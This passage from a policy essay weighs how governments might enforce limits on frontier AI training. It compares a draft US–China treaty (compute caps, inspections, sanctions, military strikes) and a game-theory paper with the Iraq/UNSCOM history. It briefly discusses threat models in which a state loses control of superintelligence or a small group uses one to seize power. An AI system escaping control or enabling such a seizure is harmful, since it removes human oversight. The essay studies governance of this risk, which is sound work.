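But the arrangement had weaknesses. Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of ASML machines before the Dutch rules took effect, and in July 2023 China announced restrictions on its exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Any of the three governments could also drop its controls without asking the others. The arrangement shows that a few allies can deny equipment to a rival, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop their own companies, which none of them had to do.

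### A developer backed by a permanent member

China could veto any Council measure against a developer it backed, and so could the United States. Bombing the developer's data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Other governments could withhold chips, or offer to restrain their own developers if the defiant one were restrained too, but they could not lawfully send in inspectors without the consent of the government backing it.

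Scher and colleagues try to get that consent in advance. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

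An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty by consensus, and a technical body would run it day to day. The technical body's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

Enforcement would go through these steps, although a party could skip some of them in an emergency:

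1. A party that suspects a violation notifies the suspected government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain itself.
2. The Executive Council can order an inspection, and the inspected state has to open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.
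4. Governments restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, they sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force.

The draft's inspection rules are weaker than those Iraq had to accept in 1991, which let UNSCOM visit any site without notice. The United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, because both have to agree to it. A party could also reject individual inspectors, and would face no more than 20 such inspections a year. The two governments would have to rely heavily on satellites, spies and whistleblowers to check on each other.

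The rules on force are very permissive. A single party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could attack it and face the Executive Council's review afterwards. Resolution 1441 left open in 2002 whether individual governments could judge a violation for themselves. These rules would let them, much as the United States wanted then. The review would restrain small states more than the United States or China, because either of those two could block a finding of misuse against itself if such findings require consensus.

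Parties would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. A small state might keep that promise because it had no choice, but the United States or China would be very unlikely to keep it if the other bombed one of its data centres.

The draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter as its legal basis, which is doubtful grounds for attacking a project that has not yet harmed anyone. A treaty also cannot take away the Charter's protection from states that never signed it. If force became necessary against such a state, Security Council authorization would be a much safer legal basis.

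The draft deals better with how an attack ends. An attacking state would have to publish its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to change a regime or take territory. Iraq had no such assurance, and American talk of removing Saddam gave it less reason to cooperate. Under the draft, however, the attacking state could usually decide for itself whether the threat had ended.

Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM and Operation Desert Fox as precedents, but warn that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work. Desert Fox is an awkward example because it had no new Security Council authorization and left Iraq without inspectors.

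Another suggestion is to build enforcement into the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, so a state that left the treaty would lose the use of them. Like snapback, this would require no new vote, and it would not depend on customs officers. But it could also let one government switch off another country's hospitals or banks in an unrelated dispute, which is a good reason for governments to refuse it.

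### Would shared fear be enough?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that governments would probably not need much enforcement. It starts by assuming, as people who want the United States to race do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival might attack before the project was finished. The state building the system could also lose control of it, or the few people in charge could use it to take over their own country. Leaders who understood these risks would prefer that nobody built it.

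The paper describes the situation as a trust dilemma. In its example, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If one state thinks the other is holding back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than 1/9, about 11 percent. With these payoffs, even quite poor inspections could provide enough trust.

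The answer depends heavily on how afraid the states are. If they are less afraid, and holding back together is worth only 3, each state has to be more than 50 percent sure that the other will hold back. If a state also thinks it could win the race safely and values this at 4, it will race whatever the other does. A defiant developer or its backer may well think this way.

In one of the paper's examples, fear of losing control does not stop the United States from building superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, so it builds first. Holding back would be the safer choice only if the second risk fell below 10 percent. Inspections might lower it that far, and so might a believable threat to stop anyone who cheats.

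Katzke and Futerman still rely on that threat. They write that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough", which means states would hold back partly because they feared an attack. The draft treaty at least specifies who may attack and when.

The model also has only two players, both states. If ten developers each had a 95 percent chance of holding back, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 60 percent. Shared fear might lead the American and Chinese governments to sign a treaty, but they would still need a way to deal with a company or a third country that was not afraid.

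### How good is the comparison with Iraq?

Iraq accepted its disarmament terms after losing a war, with foreign troops on its soil. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading AI developers work, has suffered such a defeat, and both can veto a Security Council mandate. The Council is therefore least likely to issue a mandate against the developers that matter most. Both governments might agree to limits on themselves, but that would be negotiated arms control without the coercion UNSCOM relied on.

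Evidence is another difficulty, because the case against advanced AI depends much more on forecasts than the case against Iraq did. Iraq had invaded Kuwait and gassed civilians before the Council ordered it to disarm. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of researchers who had published at or attended leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI surpassed people at all tasks. That result is alarming, but a sceptical ambassador could point out that 62 percent put the chance lower. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence of danger because they happened, although they do not establish that the next model could cause a catastrophe.

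Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors could check AI chips against the maker's delivery records, and in this respect the chips resemble Iraq's imported Scuds, nearly all of which UNSCOM could trace. A trained model is more like Iraq's bacteria, which could multiply, and inspectors could not use delivery records to determine how many copies exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit and had publicly released many of them. The draft can restrict further training of these models, but it cannot stop people from using them.

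The comparison works better for hardware. A large data centre needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and intelligence agencies probably know where most of the big ones are. Coalition planners, by contrast, did not know what Iraq's biological factory at Al Hakam was for. But from outside a data centre, a forbidden training run may look much like a model answering customers' questions.

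Chips also come from far fewer suppliers than the goods Iraq wanted. Iraq bought from 3,614 companies under the oil-for-food programme. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and ASML has no competitor for its best chipmaking machines. An embargo on new chips could work if perhaps half a dozen governments cooperated, but it would not affect chips that a developer already had.

This advantage may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the trend continued, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about eight months a year from now, twelve weeks in two years and four weeks in three years. A group of chips small enough to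 escape monitoring could eventually train a model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But Iraq's scientists were often afraid to talk, and a good idea is much easier to hide than a centrifuge. Katzke and Futerman, who are generally optimistic about verification, concede that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

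### 119 days and six months

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. If the United States and China both paused but did not stop anyone else, the next developer might need a couple of years. The table compares the six-month estimate with how quickly the Council acted after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

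| Step | Days after the invasion | Share of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Trade embargo | 4 | 2 percent |
| Permission to stop ships | 23 | 13 percent |
| Resolution 678, authorizing force | 119 | 65 percent |
| Deadline for Iraq to withdraw | 166 | 91 percent |
| Resolution 687, ordering disarmament | 244 | 134 percent |

The Council would have authorized force with about two months of the pause left, but the disarmament order would have come two months after the pause ended. Iraq was also a favourable case, because the invasion was open and no permanent member was willing to protect the invader. Allied governments have not acted faster on AI. Japan's chip equipment controls took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch controls 329 days after. The European Commission may open its first formal investigations about five months after the Hugging Face break-in.

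The comparison has limits. Six months is an estimate of how long a rival would need to reach the American level, and nobody knows how much further it would have to go to build something catastrophic. A pause might also last longer if the Chinese company depended on imported chips and could not get them.

Still, the first row of the table suggests where governments could save time. The Council imposed the embargo in four days because the invasion was obvious and cutting trade was a familiar response. With Iran, snapback restored a whole set of sanctions in 30 days because the Council had agreed on the procedure ten years earlier. Governments could agree now on a computing limit, who checks it, and which exports stop when a developer exceeds it. They would have to do this before knowing which country's developer would exceed the limit, which may make agreement easier.

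### What a shock could change

Governments may not agree on any of this until something frightening happens. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck 2025), by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, argues that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the officials who wanted to overthrow Saddam were one faction among several in the Bush administration. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but they made this faction's general worldview seem right, and the faction won the argument over policy. An AI disaster could similarly empower people with an existing agenda, even if the disaster had little to do with it. For example, after a terrorist used AI to kill thousands, the government might turn to people who mainly worried about AI escaping human control. Those people might then choose bad policies or carry out good ones badly.

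Shlegeris does not claim to be an expert on the war, and one reader objected that he had left out oil. Oil could help explain why some officials wanted to invade Iraq before 2001, but it does not rule out his account of why they got their way afterwards. A better objection is that the goal of removing Saddam was never confined to one faction, since Congress had made it official policy in 1998 by large majorities. Shlegeris could reply that hardly anyone proposed an invasion until after the September 11 attacks.

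He also says little about other countries. The attacks changed American policy but did not persuade France or Russia to authorize the invasion. An AI disaster in one country might likewise make that country's government determined to act without making the Security Council more willing to agree. A disaster that hit several permanent members at once would be more likely to unite them, though people may react less strongly to an accident than to an attack.

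A shock also does not necessarily help those who want tighter controls. Dylan Matthews, replying to the post, recalled the excitement in early 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could train an excellent model with less computing power. Many people argued that this made chip controls more important, but Matthews thought it had probably strengthened opponents of the controls by making the existing policy look futile.

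Another reader, David Manheim, concluded that people should prepare detailed plans for governing AI before a disaster happens. Such plans would help only if the people in power used them. The US State Department had organized extensive studies of how to run Iraq after Saddam, but the Pentagon, which took charge of the occupation, largely ignored them.
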